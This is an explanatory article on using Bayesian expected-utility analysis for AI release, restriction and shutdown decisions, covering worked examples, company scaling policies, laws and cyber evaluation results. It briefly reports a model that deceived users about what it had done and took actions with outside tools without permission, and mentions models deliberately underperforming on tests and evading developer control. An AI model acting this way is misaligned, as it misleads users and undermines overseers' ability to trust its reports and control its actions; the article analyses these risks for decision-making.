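# Choosing when to release or shut down an AI system by averaging utility over uncertain capabilities

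## How to choose an action by averaging over simulations

Bayesian decision analysis is a method for choosing an action when the result depends on uncertain facts. The analyst lists the available actions, assigns probabilities to the unknown facts, scores how good or bad each possible result would be, and chooses the action with the best average score. Common textbook examples include medical screening, payments to survey respondents, and radon in people's basements.

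An AI developer faces the same kind of choice. The developer can't be sure whether a new model could give real help to someone building a biological weapon, or break into a well-defended network unaided, because evaluations, which test what a model can do under fixed conditions, measure such abilities only partly. The developer still has to decide whether to publish the model, limit who can use it, hold it back or, if people are already using it, pause it or shut it down. Decision analysis would turn the uncertain test results into a rule for that choice, including the score at which the preferred action changes. For AI this is still mostly a proposal, although people have built parts of it. The method is easier to understand in cases where the whole calculation exists.

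### A commuter with four ways to work

The manual for Stan, a programming language for Bayesian statistics, contains a small one. Stan's *Example decision analysis* concerns a commuter who can walk, use a bike share, take public transport or hail a cab, and who has a record of 200 trips from the past year. The four modes of travel are the *actions*. What a trip brings, a cost c in dollars and a time t in hours, is the *outcome*. *Utility* is a single number for how good an outcome is. This commuter values an hour at $25, so

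U(c, t) = −(c + 25t)

and a $4 trip that takes half an hour scores −16.5.

Tomorrow's travel time is uncertain because traffic varies from day to day and because 200 trips, spread over four modes, give only a rough estimate of how long a typical or bad cab ride takes. The example uses a lognormal distribution (a bell curve for the logarithm of the time) for each mode's travel times, with one parameter for the typical trip and another for the spread.

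A *prior distribution* gives probabilities to the values of those parameters before anyone looks at the record. The prior here is very loose, with about a one-in-three chance that the median trip takes less than 24 seconds or more than six days. The *likelihood* is the probability of the recorded trips under each candidate set of parameter values. Multiplying the prior by the likelihood, and rescaling so that the probabilities sum to one, gives the *posterior distribution*, which is what the commuter should believe about the parameters after seeing the record. Parameter values that make the record improbable become less probable themselves, so a median trip of six days soon has almost no probability. The *posterior predictive distribution* gives probabilities for the length of the next trip. It averages over the possible parameter values, weighted by their posterior probabilities, so it reflects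 both the variation in traffic and the commuter's uncertainty about typical traffic.

The rest of the method fits into four steps, which Stan's *Outline of decision analysis* takes from *Bayesian Data Analysis*, the textbook by Andrew Gelman and co-authors:

1. List the decisions that are open, D, and the outcomes that could follow, X.
2. For each decision d, give a probability distribution p(x | d) over the outcomes. This will normally be the posterior predictive distribution.
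3. Write a utility function U(x) that assigns a number to every outcome.
4. Choose the decision with the highest expected utility.

In symbols, the chosen decision is

d* = argmax E[U(x) | d]

where E stands for an average weighted by probability and argmax for "the d that makes this largest". The decision d has no probability of its own, a point made in *BDA lecture 10a*, a set of slides on the textbook's chapter, because the decision maker controls it. Many authors work with loss, which is utility with the sign reversed. As Stan's *Decision Analysis* notes, minimizing expected loss picks the same action.

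The average in step 4 is an integral over every possible outcome, and for most realistic models nobody can work it out by hand. Simulation gets around this. A computer samples S sets of parameter values from the posterior, so that probable values turn up often and improbable ones seldom. Each set is a *posterior draw*, one complete guess at how things stand. The computer scores every action under every draw and takes the mean:

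expected utility of d ≈ [U(d, draw 1) + U(d, draw 2) + … + U(d, draw S)] / S

The best action is the one with the highest mean utility. Some outcomes, such as traffic, remain random even when the parameters are fixed. In those cases, the program simulates one outcome for each draw of the parameters and calculates its utility. Three invented draws for two of the commuter's options show the arithmetic.

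| Draw | Bike | Utility | Cab | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $3, 0.6 hours | −18.0 | $18, 0.3 hours | −25.5 |
| 2 | $3, 0.9 hours | −25.5 | $22, 0.5 hours | −34.5 |
| 3 | $3, 1.2 hours | −33.0 | $20, 0.4 hours | −30.0 |
| Mean | | −25.5 | | −30.0 |

The cab is the better choice in the third draw, but the bike is better on average, so the commuter cycles. A real analysis uses thousands of draws. In *Decision theory*, a university course page, Sahlin ran the full program on 50 simulated trips and took 4,000 draws. Walking was typically the slowest and cheapest mode in those trips. It came out best at −18.5, ahead of the bike share at −32.2, public transport at −39.5 and the cab at −51.0.

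Sahlin's code also avoids a mistake in the manual's program, which passes time and cost to the utility function in the wrong order. The manual's program therefore counts each dollar spent as a $25 loss and each hour as a $1 loss, but it still runs and prints a ranking. The statistical analysis can't reveal this kind of mistake because the data are about how long trips take, not what the commuter wants.

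### Radon, and a threshold that comes out of the sums

Radon is a radioactive gas that seeps out of the soil into houses. *Analysis of Benefits and Costs of Radon Reduction Strategies* (Krop, Bowles and colleagues, 2025) describes it as the second leading cause of lung cancer, after tobacco. Since 1986 the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) has advised households to test for radon and to fix any house above an "action level" of 4 picocuries per liter of air (pCi/L). This policy applies a threshold to an uncertain measurement. *Analysis of Local Decisions Using Hierarchical Modeling* (Gelman, Krantz and colleagues, 1999) uses decision analysis to work out what to recommend instead, and *Should you measure the radon concentration in your home?* (Price and Gelman, 2004) explains that analysis for general readers.

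The first difficulty is that the common radon test is a noisy and upward-biased measure of long-term exposure. Lung cancer risk depends on the air people breathe throughout the house over many years. The test runs for only a few days, while radon levels vary with the weather and the season, and it is usually done in the basement, where the concentration is often two or three times that of the upper floors. Price and Gelman had about 55,000 of these short-term results, from random samples of homes in most states, but year-long measurements on every floor from only about 5,700 homes. The surveys had missed some of the country's roughly 3,000 counties altogether.

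A *hierarchical model* makes better use of such data by treating each county's typical level as a draw from a distribution that the counties share, so that measurements in one county give some information about the others. Price and Gelman give the example of finding that 86 of Minnesota's 87 counties have typical levels between 2 and 5 pCi/L. The last one probably does too, even if nobody has tested a house there. *Bayesian prediction of mean indoor radon concentrations for Minnesota counties* (1996) had already used this method to separate real differences between counties from chance variation in small samples. The national model also takes into account surface radium, local geology, how cold the winters are, and whether the house has a basement. It includes a term for each county to account for differences these factors don't explain, and uses the 5,700 careful measurements to correct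 the bias of the short tests.

The result is a probability distribution for the radon level in a house that nobody has tested yet. In Lebanon County, Pennsylvania, one of the worst counties in the country for radon, houses with living space in the basement have a median level of 6.4 pCi/L, and about two thirds of them have levels between 2.9 and 14. For houses without a basement in Sacramento, California, the median is 0.4.

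Next comes the utility function, which Price and Gelman write as a loss: dollars spent, plus C times the expected number of deaths over thirty years, where C is the dollar value of saving a life. They took C from the EPA's own threshold. An average household living at 4 pCi/L can expect 0.02 radon deaths over thirty years. Fixing the house costs about $2,000 and brings the level down to 2, which halves the risk. If 4 really is the level at which fixing and doing nothing come out equal, then

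0.02 C = 2,000 + 0.01 C

and C is $200,000. Canada's action level at the time, 20 pCi/L, implied only about $22,000 by the same reasoning. Price and Gelman call $200,000 low for a rich country. To readers who dislike pricing lives at all, they reply that any finite spending on safety already implies a price, and that a badly chosen testing plan wastes lives whatever the price is.

The same equation can be run forward. Let s be a household's expected deaths for each pCi/L, which is 0.005 for the average household. Fixing a house at level r saves s(r − 2) lives, and is worth the money when r is above

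R = 2 + 2,000 / (C × s)

R must be 4 for the average household. Smokers run a far higher risk from the same air, so their s is larger and their action level is lower. If a life is worth the same in both kinds of household, a single national action level cannot be right for both.

A homeowner can do nothing, fix the house at once, or spend $50 on a good long-term test and then decide. The test is worth only as much as the better decisions it leads to, so the analysis settles the last decision first and works backward. With C at $200,000, each pCi/L costs the average household $1,000 in expected loss. Doing nothing loses $1,000 × r. Fixing loses $2,000 plus $1,000 times either r or 2, whichever is smaller. Testing loses $50 plus the cheaper of those two once r is known. Averaging each loss over the county's distribution, with Price and Gelman's inputs and a test that makes no errors, gives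 these expected losses:

| House | Do nothing | Fix at once | Test, then decide |
|---|---|---|---|
| Lebanon County, Pennsylvania, basement in use | $8,730 | $3,960 | $3,670 |
| Montgomery County, Maryland, basement in use | $1,840 | $3,360 | $1,750 |
| Sacramento, California, no basement | $530 | $2,520 | $580 |

The Maryland house has a median level of 1.4 pCi/L, far below the action level of 4, so an owner who relied on a single best guess would take no action. But about 8% of such houses are above 4, some of them well above it. These high draws are common enough to justify a $50 test in Maryland, but too rare to justify one in Sacramento.

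Price and Gelman estimate that if every household in the country followed advice of this kind, about 26% of the 70 million houses in contact with the ground would be tested, the total cost would be $7.3 billion, and 84,000 lives would be saved over thirty years. They estimate that the common practice of doing one short test in every house would cost $21 billion and save 55,000 lives. Most of the waste comes from false alarms. At $25 a test and $2,000 a repair, $21 billion covers all the tests and more than nine million repairs, but only about 6% of homes, some four million, are truly above 4 pCi/L.

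The 1999 paper makes a smaller claim, that the same number of lives could be saved as under the official recommendations for about 40% less money. That figure is safer because the later one is measured against a simplified version of the EPA's advice. Both calculations rest on the assumptions that people follow the recommendations and that risk rises linearly with dose. The second assumption is extrapolated from uranium miners who breathed 20 pCi/L or more. Price and Gelman concede that studies of lower concentrations had not settled whether there is any risk at 4 pCi/L.

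Berkeley Lab (2000) announced a website where homeowners could run the analysis for their own house, but the official action level did not change. Krop and colleagues, in their report for the EPA, now find testing cost-effective even in low-radon areas, which is the opposite of the advice for Sacramento. They vary the assumptions from scenario to scenario and check whether the net benefit stays positive, whereas the earlier analysis averaged over a distribution for each house. Much of the disagreement is probably due to the value of C, though. For a program that tests two million homes, they report $9 billion to $20 billion in net benefit and 3,100 to 8,000 deaths avoided, or between $2.5 million and $3 million per death avoided. Setting C to $3 million in the older formula lowers the average household's action level from 4 to about 2.1 pCi/L. The Sacramento homeowner should then buy the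 test too, even with the same beliefs about the house's radon.

### Launch or roll back

Companies make a decision more like a model release whenever they change a product. *Scalable Decisions using a Bayesian Decision-Theoretic Approach* (Ng and Imbens, 2026) presents a procedure built for Amazon, which tests new supply-chain policies in randomized experiments and must then launch each one or roll it back. A policy often improves one measure of performance and worsens another. Amazon's teams had been judging each measure separately, by statistical significance, and then arguing about the policy's overall effect.

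Ng and Imbens write w₁, w₂ and so on for the policy's true effects on each measure, λ₁, λ₂ and so on for the weight the business gives each one, and c₀ and c₁ for the costs of rolling back and of launching. The loss function is

loss from rolling back = (λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …) + c₀

loss from launching = −(λ₁w₁ + λ₂w₂ + …) + c₁

The true effects are not observed, so the procedure samples them from the posterior, computes the loss from each action for every draw, and recommends the action with the smaller average loss. This is equivalent to launching when the posterior mean of the weighted sum is greater than (c₁ − c₀)/2. Because the loss is linear in the effects, the posterior mean alone would give the same answer, regardless of the posterior's spread. The draws become necessary when the loss is nonlinear, as it would be for a capability that does little harm up to some level and a great deal beyond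 it.

The prior is estimated from earlier experiments with a hierarchical model much like the one for counties. In 20 simulated experiments, using this prior cut the mean squared error on one measure from 16,800 to 20. The true effects in those simulations were all zero, so a prior centered close to zero was bound to do well.

Choosing the weights was harder than doing the statistics. One real policy had lowered a measure that Amazon wants high and raised one that it wants low, so Amazon should roll it back under any sensible weights. For a second policy, the decision depended entirely on how much Amazon would invest for each unit of better customer experience. Ng and Imbens consider three ways of settling such a question, all of them flawed. Managers can state the weights, but they disagree with one another. Analysts can infer the weights from past launch decisions, but there may be no set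 of weights that fits them all, and if the past decisions were bad, the new ones will be too. A forecasting model can translate customer experience into future revenue, but the decision then depends on a forecast that is often impossible to check.

### The four inputs for an AI system

A release decision needs its own version of each input to the radon table. The *set of actions* is the easiest to write down. It includes releasing the system to everyone, giving access only to vetted users, not releasing it, pausing or shutting it down if it is already in use, and perhaps testing for another month before any of these.

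For an AI system, a *posterior distribution for capability* replaces the distribution for the radon level in an untested house. An evaluation score, like a short basement test, is a noisy measurement of something related to the quantity of interest. A basement test overstates the radon a family breathes, but an evaluation may well understate capability, because a model can often do more than its testers got it to do.

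The analysis also needs a *model from capability to consequences*, which corresponds to the dose-response curve. Radon researchers could start from cohorts of miners with known exposures and deaths, but even they had to extrapolate to the levels found in homes. AI risk analysts have no such cohorts for the worst outcomes, so they will have to rely on expert judgment and models of how an attack would unfold.

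The last input is a *utility function* that puts the harms and benefits of release on the same scale. The EPA's action level implied a price for a life, whether or not anyone chose it. A capability threshold also implies such a price, along with a value for whatever people lose when a useful model is not released.

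## What a deployment threshold is and who sets it now

People who write rules for AI releases use "threshold" for four limits. A *capability threshold* is a level of ability at which a developer must add stronger safeguards or stop, such as being able to give a science graduate significant help with making a biological weapon. A *risk threshold* limits the probability and severity of harm, for example to at most a 1-in-10,000 chance per year of an attack that kills more than a thousand people. A *score threshold* is the evaluation result at which the preferred action changes, such as 60% on a set of laboratory questions. A *probability threshold* limits the posterior probability that the system is dangerous, for example to 1%.

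These limits can conflict when applied to the same model. Suppose, using invented numbers, that a developer has adopted all four of those examples and its new model answers 52% of the laboratory questions correctly. The developer's specialists think the model couldn't give a graduate significant help, but they see an 8% chance that they are wrong. They estimate that, if they are wrong, public access with safeguards would add 1 in 2,000 to the yearly chance of an attack. Open weights, which would let anyone remove the safeguards, would add 1 in 200.

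| Threshold | Limit | This model | Public access | Open weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Capability | No significant help | Best guess: below the limit | Release | Release |
| Score | 60% | 52% | Release | Release |
| Probability | 1% | 8% | Withhold | Withhold |
| Risk, per year | 1 in 10,000 | 1 in 25,000 with public access, 1 in 2,500 with open weights | Release | Withhold |

The model passes the capability threshold because the specialists used a plug-in estimate, which ignores the 8%. It passes the score threshold because whoever picked 60% did not consider how much doubt a score of 52% leaves. It fails the probability threshold however good the safeguards are. Only the risk threshold gives different results for public access and open weights, and none of the four accounts for what people would gain from using the model.

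### The simplest threshold that counts benefits

Suppose a model is either safe or dangerous, and p is the posterior probability that it is dangerous. Releasing it gains b if it is safe and loses L if it is dangerous, while withholding it gives 0. The expected utility of release is

(1 − p)b − pL

which is above zero when

p < b / (b + L)

If the loss would be 100 times the gain, the cutoff is 1/101, or just under 1%. The cutoff is about 9% if the loss would be 10 times the gain, and about 1 in 10,000 if it would be 10,000 times the gain. Only the ratio of L to b matters, so the developer doesn't need a dollar value for either. The model in the table, with p at 8%, would be worth releasing only if L were less than 11.5 times b.

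This rule gives a cutoff on a probability, but developers usually want a cutoff on a test score. Karlin and Rubin, in *The Theory of Decision Procedures for Distributions with Monotone Likelihood Ratio* (1956), showed when a single score cutoff is the best rule. The preferred action must change only once as capability rises, from release to withhold, and higher scores must be consistently better evidence of higher capability. Help with biological weapons probably meets the condition on actions, because more help to an attacker is always worse. A model that deliberately does badly on tests breaks the condition on scores, because a very low score might come from a very capable model.

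Hacking ability may violate the condition on actions. A weak model is harmless and mildly useful. A stronger one might let attackers find software flaws faster than defenders can repair them. An even stronger one might let defenders find and fix nearly every flaw before anyone exploits it. Suppose release is worth +1 for the weak model, −4 for the middling one and +2 for the very strong one. The best rule is then to release a model if its ability is below a lower cutoff or above an upper one. If the developer thinks the model is equally likely to be weak or very strong, a plug-in estimate halfway between the two would lead the developer to withhold it. Averaging the value of release over the two possibilities gives +1.5, which favors release.

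### Approval rules that cap one kind of mistake

Engineers often use approval rules that don't account for benefits or losses. Jiang and Yang (2026), in *Bayesian Deployment Approval for Learned Landing Controllers under Finite Rollout Validation*, apply one to software that lands a simulated aircraft. They trained controllers by trial and error, froze them at 12 stages of training, and tested each frozen version on up to 100 landings with random starting conditions, sensor noise and other disturbances. A landing counted as safe only if it met every limit on position, speed, pitch and ground contact.

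In this test, a controller is fit for use if its true probability of landing safely is at least 95%. The prior treats every value of that probability as equally likely. After S safe and F unsafe landings, the posterior is Beta(1 + S, 1 + F), a standard distribution for an unknown proportion. The controller is approved when the posterior probability that it is fit reaches 95%, rejected when that probability falls to 5%, and otherwise tested further. No decision is made before the 30th landing.

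For a controller that has landed safely n times out of n, the probability that it is fit is

1 − 0.95ⁿ⁺¹

Ten safe landings out of ten give only 43%. Approval takes 58 landings with no failures or 92 with one, while four failures in the first 30 are enough for rejection. Jiang and Yang rejected nine of the 12 controllers, left two undecided after 100 landings and approved one at landing 74. The approval at landing 74 doesn't follow from the settings they list, but this error doesn't affect the logic of the rule.

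The rule caps the posterior chance of wrongly approving an unfit controller at 5%. This is the same cutoff as b/(b + L) when L is 19 times b. An operator who thinks a wrongful approval is 100 times as bad as a rightful one is good should require 89 flawless landings instead of 58. Jiang and Yang don't derive their 5% from gains and losses. They focus on false approval because its consequences may be more severe, and they leave the harm of rejecting a good controller to future decision-theoretic work. Leaving it out matters little in a simulator, where another landing is easy to run. A developer that can't easily run more tests could withhold a very useful model because of a cap that nobody had compared with the model's benefits.

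The cap also treats all unfit controllers alike, whether they land safely 94% of the time or 50%. A decision analysis that valued each landing separately could reach a different answer. After 40 flawless landings, the probability that a controller is fit is 88%, so Jiang and Yang would keep testing it. But its expected failure rate is 2.4%, so an operator who loses ten times as much from a failed landing as it gains from a safe one would do better to use the controller than to leave it on the ground.

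### The thresholds that companies have written

AI companies set most of their own thresholds, and nearly all of them are capability thresholds. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), in version 3.4 from July, has four:

- **Known chemical and biological weapons.** The model can significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, such as an undergraduate science degree, to make and use weapons that could do catastrophic damage.
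- **New chemical and biological weapons.** A well-funded team could use the model in place of one of the world's few leading specialists, and the resulting weapon could do as much harm as COVID-19 or more.
- **Sabotage.** People rely on the model so heavily, and give it so much access, that it could plausibly raise the odds of a later global catastrophe in a way nobody could reverse.
- **Automated research.** The model could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost, or AI progress has doubled in speed, plausibly because of automation.

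Crossing one of these thresholds doesn't automatically block a release. For known weapons, Anthropic promises to keep protections at least as strong as its present ones, which include access controls, defenses against theft of the model's weights, and classifiers that block dangerous exchanges. Every three to six months, it must also explain in a published Risk Report whether the benefits of its models justify their risks. An expected-utility calculation would make the same comparison, but the policy doesn't require Anthropic to estimate the probability of harm or measure harms and benefits on a common scale.

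Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer make the final decision. The board and the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a separate body that helps oversee the company, must also approve the report if the case for going ahead depends heavily on *marginal risk*, the risk that Anthropic's models add to what other companies' models already pose.

The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework sets two capability levels in each of three areas: biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. A model at the "High" level could make existing routes to severe harm more dangerous, and OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the "Critical" level could open unprecedented routes to harm, and OpenAI must have safeguards even while developing it. Severe harm means thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage.

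The September 2025 version of Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework uses "critical capability levels" and adds early-warning tests, with an alert score set low enough to be triggered before a model reaches a critical level. Once a model reaches that level, the company's own reviewers must accept a written argument that the remaining risk is acceptable before an external launch. Neither company gives a figure for the probability of severe harm that would make a release unacceptable.

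### Why Anthropic dropped its commitment to pause

Anthropic's original policy, from September 2023, was a set of if-then commitments. If a model passed a certain capability level, the company had to have matching safeguards in place or pause. It planned to identify those levels with tests chosen in advance and designed so that a model would trigger them well before it became dangerous.

In October 2024 Anthropic replaced the chosen tests with a requirement to argue that a model was "sufficiently far" from each threshold. It also dropped its rule requiring a sixfold buffer, because evaluation methods weren't precise enough to justify that figure. These changes moved the policy from a score threshold towards a probability threshold, but Anthropic didn't give a number for how sure it had to be.

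Version 3.0, in February 2026, removed the commitment to pause. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons. The first was what it called a "zone of ambiguity" around the thresholds. Its models now passed most of the quick biology tests, so it could no longer make a strong case that the risk was low, but the tests alone couldn't show that the risk was high. It had supported a long laboratory trial to find out, but the results were ambiguous, and such studies take so long that more powerful models exist by the time they end. Second, it cited a political climate hostile to regulation. Third, it doubted that any company could meet the hardest requirements alone, such as protecting a model's weights from the most capable state hackers.

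Another reason is that declaring a threshold crossed would have forced Anthropic into very costly safeguards or a pause, which gave the company a motive not to declare it, as Williams and Freund explain in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*. Anthropic also had considerable room for judgment. On February 10, it reported that Claude Opus 4.6 had not crossed the research threshold then in force, the ability to fully automate the work of an entry-level researcher. It added that ruling this out was becoming harder and more subjective than it would like, and it published a report on the model's sabotage risks anyway. Two weeks later, version 3.0 replaced that threshold with a much higher one.

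Anthropic's main argument for version 3.0 is about competitors. If it pauses and less careful companies carry on, it says, the world may end up less safe. The b/(b + L) rule assumed that withholding a model gives 0, which is wrong if part of the harm will happen anyway. Let m be the share of the loss that other companies' models would cause even if this company held back. The cutoff then becomes

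p < b / (b + (1 − m)L)

If L is 100 times b and m is 90%, the company should release at any probability of danger up to about 9%, instead of 1%. The calculation is sound for one company that can't influence the others, but it is much less reassuring when every company uses it. Each company takes the others' releases as given, so they all release models that each would have withheld if the others had too.

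The policy partly protects against this. Anthropic must say publicly when its models pose a large risk in absolute terms, even if they add little to the total. It also promises to delay a highly capable model as needed to contain catastrophic risk if it has a clear lead, and to match its competitors' safety measures if they can all show that they have contained that risk. Neither promise applies in a close race with careless competitors.

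Williams and Freund disliked the change at first and still think it makes Anthropic more likely to release models with unacceptable risks. They now view it more positively, partly because they had never expected the company to pause. The old policy also let the company weaken its safeguards if a competitor without equivalent ones was about to cross a threshold. They prefer an honest policy to a promise the company won't keep, but they object that Anthropic still mostly assesses its own work.

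The later versions make smaller changes. Version 3.1, in April, made explicit that Anthropic may still pause whenever it thinks it should. Version 3.2 gave the Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to request outside reviews of the Risk Reports, and version 3.3 revised the threshold for new weapons. In version 3.4, Anthropic clarified that it does not count the automated research threshold as crossed if AI tools are only keeping progress steady when it would otherwise have slowed.

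### What the law requires

California's SB 53, signed in September 2025, defines a catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a frontier model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must involve expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, a cyberattack or serious crime that the model commits without meaningful human oversight, or a model evading its developer's or user's control. This definition sets the severity part of a risk threshold but puts no number on the probability. The law requires large developers to publish their thresholds but lets them choose what those are. Anthropic's own policy uses "catastrophic risk" in its plain sense, and a separate document covers the statutory definition.

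New York's RAISE Act was stricter when the legislature passed it in June 2025. It banned deploying a model that would create an "unreasonable risk" of critical harm, defined as at least 100 deaths or serious injuries, or at least $1 billion in damage. That ban was a true risk threshold, although a court would have had to decide what was unreasonable. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act that December after agreeing on amendments that replaced much of the text with wording modeled on California's.

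The European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025, requires companies that sign it to define measurable risk tiers for each serious risk, based at least partly on capabilities, and to explain why they consider a given tier acceptable. They may go ahead with a model only if they judge its risks acceptable after leaving a *safety margin*, whose size they choose. The margin must allow for tests that failed to draw out the model's full ability, improvements after testing, and safeguards that people get around.

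The b/(b + L) rule would set the size of that margin. Suppose the posterior distribution for a model's capability is a bell curve with standard deviation σ, and the model becomes dangerous at level T. If L is 100 times b, the developer should release the model only when its average estimate of capability is at least 2.33σ below T. If L is 19 times b, as in the landing rule, 1.64σ is enough. Better tests make σ smaller, so the developer can safely release models closer to T.

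### Four release decisions

No developer published an expected-utility calculation for any of the decisions below, so the reasoning has to come from what the companies announced.

In May 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with a stronger set of safeguards, called ASL-3, aimed mainly at chemical and biological weapons. It had not established that the model crossed the capability threshold for such weapons, but it could no longer rule this out. The decision resembles applying a probability threshold, because the company acted on the chance of danger without waiting for proof. It gave no figure for that chance or for the level it would have accepted. The safeguards' low cost probably made the choice easier, and Anthropic later described the costs to the company as reasonable. If safeguards cost k and prevent a loss of L that would otherwise occur with probability p, they are worth having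 whenever p is above k/L, which can be very small.

In April 2026 Anthropic released Claude Mythos Preview only to selected organizations, to use in securing their software, because of a sharp increase in the model's hacking ability. The company's policy had no capability threshold for hacking, so its leaders made the decision without a written threshold to apply. As Williams and Freund point out, earlier versions of the policy had kept cyber operations under assessment without making them a formal category, and version 3.0 removed them altogether. Giving defenders the model first makes sense if hacking ability has two cutoffs, as in the example above, because defenders then have time to repair flaws before attackers can use the same model to look for them.

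In September 2026 OpenAI cancelled GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. *OpenAI Scraps Release of New AI Model Over Safety Concerns* (Zeff, 2026) reports that Saachi Jain, the company's head of safety systems, told the Wall Street Journal that the model was worse than its predecessor in two ways. It was more deceptive and didn't always tell users the truth about what it had and hadn't done. It also went ahead with tasks without asking permission, sometimes using outside tools when that might be unsafe. The model was better than earlier ones at finishing difficult tasks unaided, so OpenAI gave up a benefit by cancelling it.

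The closest match is a score threshold that uses the previous model's results as the standard. Deception isn't one of the three areas in OpenAI's 2025 framework, so a model could be deceptive and still stay below every capability threshold there. Outside experts had little to check the decision against. In the Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to news that Open AI has halted roll out*, Fazl Barez of Oxford welcomed the cancellation but called for a way to determine how companies make such choices. Andrea Baronchelli of City St George's, University of London, noted that OpenAI's information didn't show how likely the model was to cause harm. Without that probability, outsiders can't apply b/(b + L) to the case.

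On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, disclosed three separate delays, which some news coverage conflated. CyberScoop's *Anthropic announces six-week delay for latest frontier model to address security* (2026) quotes him on two of them. The company had paused the general release of new frontier models until it could improve the classifiers that catch misuse, and it had held back full internal use of one model while it strengthened its monitoring. Third, Anthropic delayed training its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei says that the time is mainly for protecting the model's weights and improving its alignment, meaning how well its behavior matches what people intend, and that no safety incident prompted the delay.

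The pause on general release resembles a capability threshold with a safeguard requirement. Amodei objected that the classifiers weren't good enough for more capable models, but he didn't say how often they failed or how much they had to improve. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) rejects the idea that AI development is a roll of "grim cosmic dice" and argues that developers can change the probability of disaster by how they build and test.

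The simple rule leaves out that possibility, because it treats p as given. To include it, suppose a delay costs d and lowers the probability of danger from p to q. Delaying and then releasing beats releasing at once when

(p − q)(b + L) > d

With L at 100 times b, a delay that cuts the probability from 0.8% to 0.4% is worth about 0.4b, so waiting is better if it loses less than 40% of the release's value. The simple rule would have led to immediate release, because the model was already under the 1% cutoff. Amodei's comments on the training delay bear on d, the value lost by waiting. He called six weeks "very substantial" in a race where the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He gave no estimate of the probabilities p and q.

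Amodei also wants governments to take over part of the decision. Ortutay (2026) reports in *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* that he proposed blocking the training or deployment of models that pass certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. This is close to the commitment Anthropic withdrew in February, but it would also bind Anthropic's competitors. According to CyberScoop, he suggested that Congress could authorize a federal body, the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, to decide when a pause is warranted.

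## From evaluation results to a distribution over capability

To apply the rule p < b / (b + L), a developer has to estimate p, the probability that a system is dangerous, largely from test results. Reports on AI models often conflate three quantities. The *observed score* is what happened in the test, such as 2 successes in 10 runs. The *success rate*, written θ, is the share of runs the model would complete if testers repeated the test indefinitely with the same task, tools, prompts and computing budget. The *ability that matters* is what people could do with the model outside the test, such as break into a company that has its own security team.

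More runs of the same test narrow the range of plausible values for θ, but they don't reduce the uncertainty about how θ relates to the ability that matters. A real company may be much harder to attack than a simulated one.

### The beta-binomial model

Suppose a model completes k runs out of n, and each run succeeds with the same probability θ, whatever happened in the others. Any particular sequence of k successes and n − k failures then has probability θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ. A uniform prior treats every value of θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely, so multiplying by it leaves the shape of this expression unchanged:

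p(θ | k, n) ∝ θᵏ(1 − θ)ⁿ⁻ᵏ

Rescaled to sum to one, this is Beta(k + 1, n − k + 1), the distribution that Jiang and Yang used for their simulated landings. Its mean is

(k + 1) / (n + 2)

The uniform prior has the same effect as observing one extra success and one extra failure. More generally, if a Beta prior has mean m and the weight of κ runs, the posterior mean after k successes in n runs is (κm + k) / (κ + n). The prior's weight in that mean is κ / (κ + n). With κ = 2, this is about 17% after 10 runs and 6% after 31.

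A prior this weak usually matters little. *Fast Bayesian Methods for Uncertainty Quantification in Sparse AI Evaluation* (Ergun, Wang et al., 2026) used 17.7 million public test results to choose a value of m for each AI system, then predicted results for 79 pairs of systems and benchmarks from at most 31 outcomes each. On average, its predictions were very slightly worse than with m set to 0.5 every time.

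### Ten runs on a simulated company network

The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) has built a simulated company network called The Last Ones (TLO), which it describes as having four subnets and about 20 hosts. A model starts with access to the network and must carry out a 32-step attack, from scouting the machines to taking over the whole network. AISI estimates that the attack would take a human expert about 20 hours.

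The AI Security Institute (AISI)'s *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* reported that Claude Mythos Preview was the first model to finish, succeeding in 3 of its 10 runs. Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4 had also been given 10 runs each, so both had scored 0 of 10. At the end of April 2026, AISI announced that GPT-5.5 had finished in 2 of 10 runs (Axios, *OpenAI isn't far behind Mythos' hacking powers*, 2026). In May, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reported 6 of 10 for a later saved version (checkpoint) of Mythos Preview and 3 of 10 for GPT-5.5.

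| Model | Runs completed | Posterior mean of θ | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6; GPT-5.4 | 0 of 10 | 0.083 | 0.002 to 0.285 |
| GPT-5.5, as first reported | 2 of 10 | 0.25 | 0.060 to 0.518 |
| Mythos Preview, early checkpoint; GPT-5.5 in May | 3 of 10 | 0.333 | 0.109 to 0.610 |
| Mythos Preview, newer checkpoint | 6 of 10 | 0.583 | 0.308 to 0.833 |

The intervals are very wide. Axios took the April results, along with some shorter hacking tasks, as a sign that GPT-5.5 was nearly as good as Mythos Preview. The April TLO results alone, with 2 completions for GPT-5.5 and 3 for Mythos Preview, give a 68% probability that Mythos Preview had the higher success rate. The May figures of 3 and 6 raise this to 90%.

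Counting only completed runs also discards information. The early checkpoint of Mythos Preview got through 22 of the 32 steps on average, and Opus 4.6 got through 16. Opus 4.6 completed 0 of 10 runs, the same result as a model that failed at the first step every time. An analyst who modeled the steps would learn more from the same ten runs.

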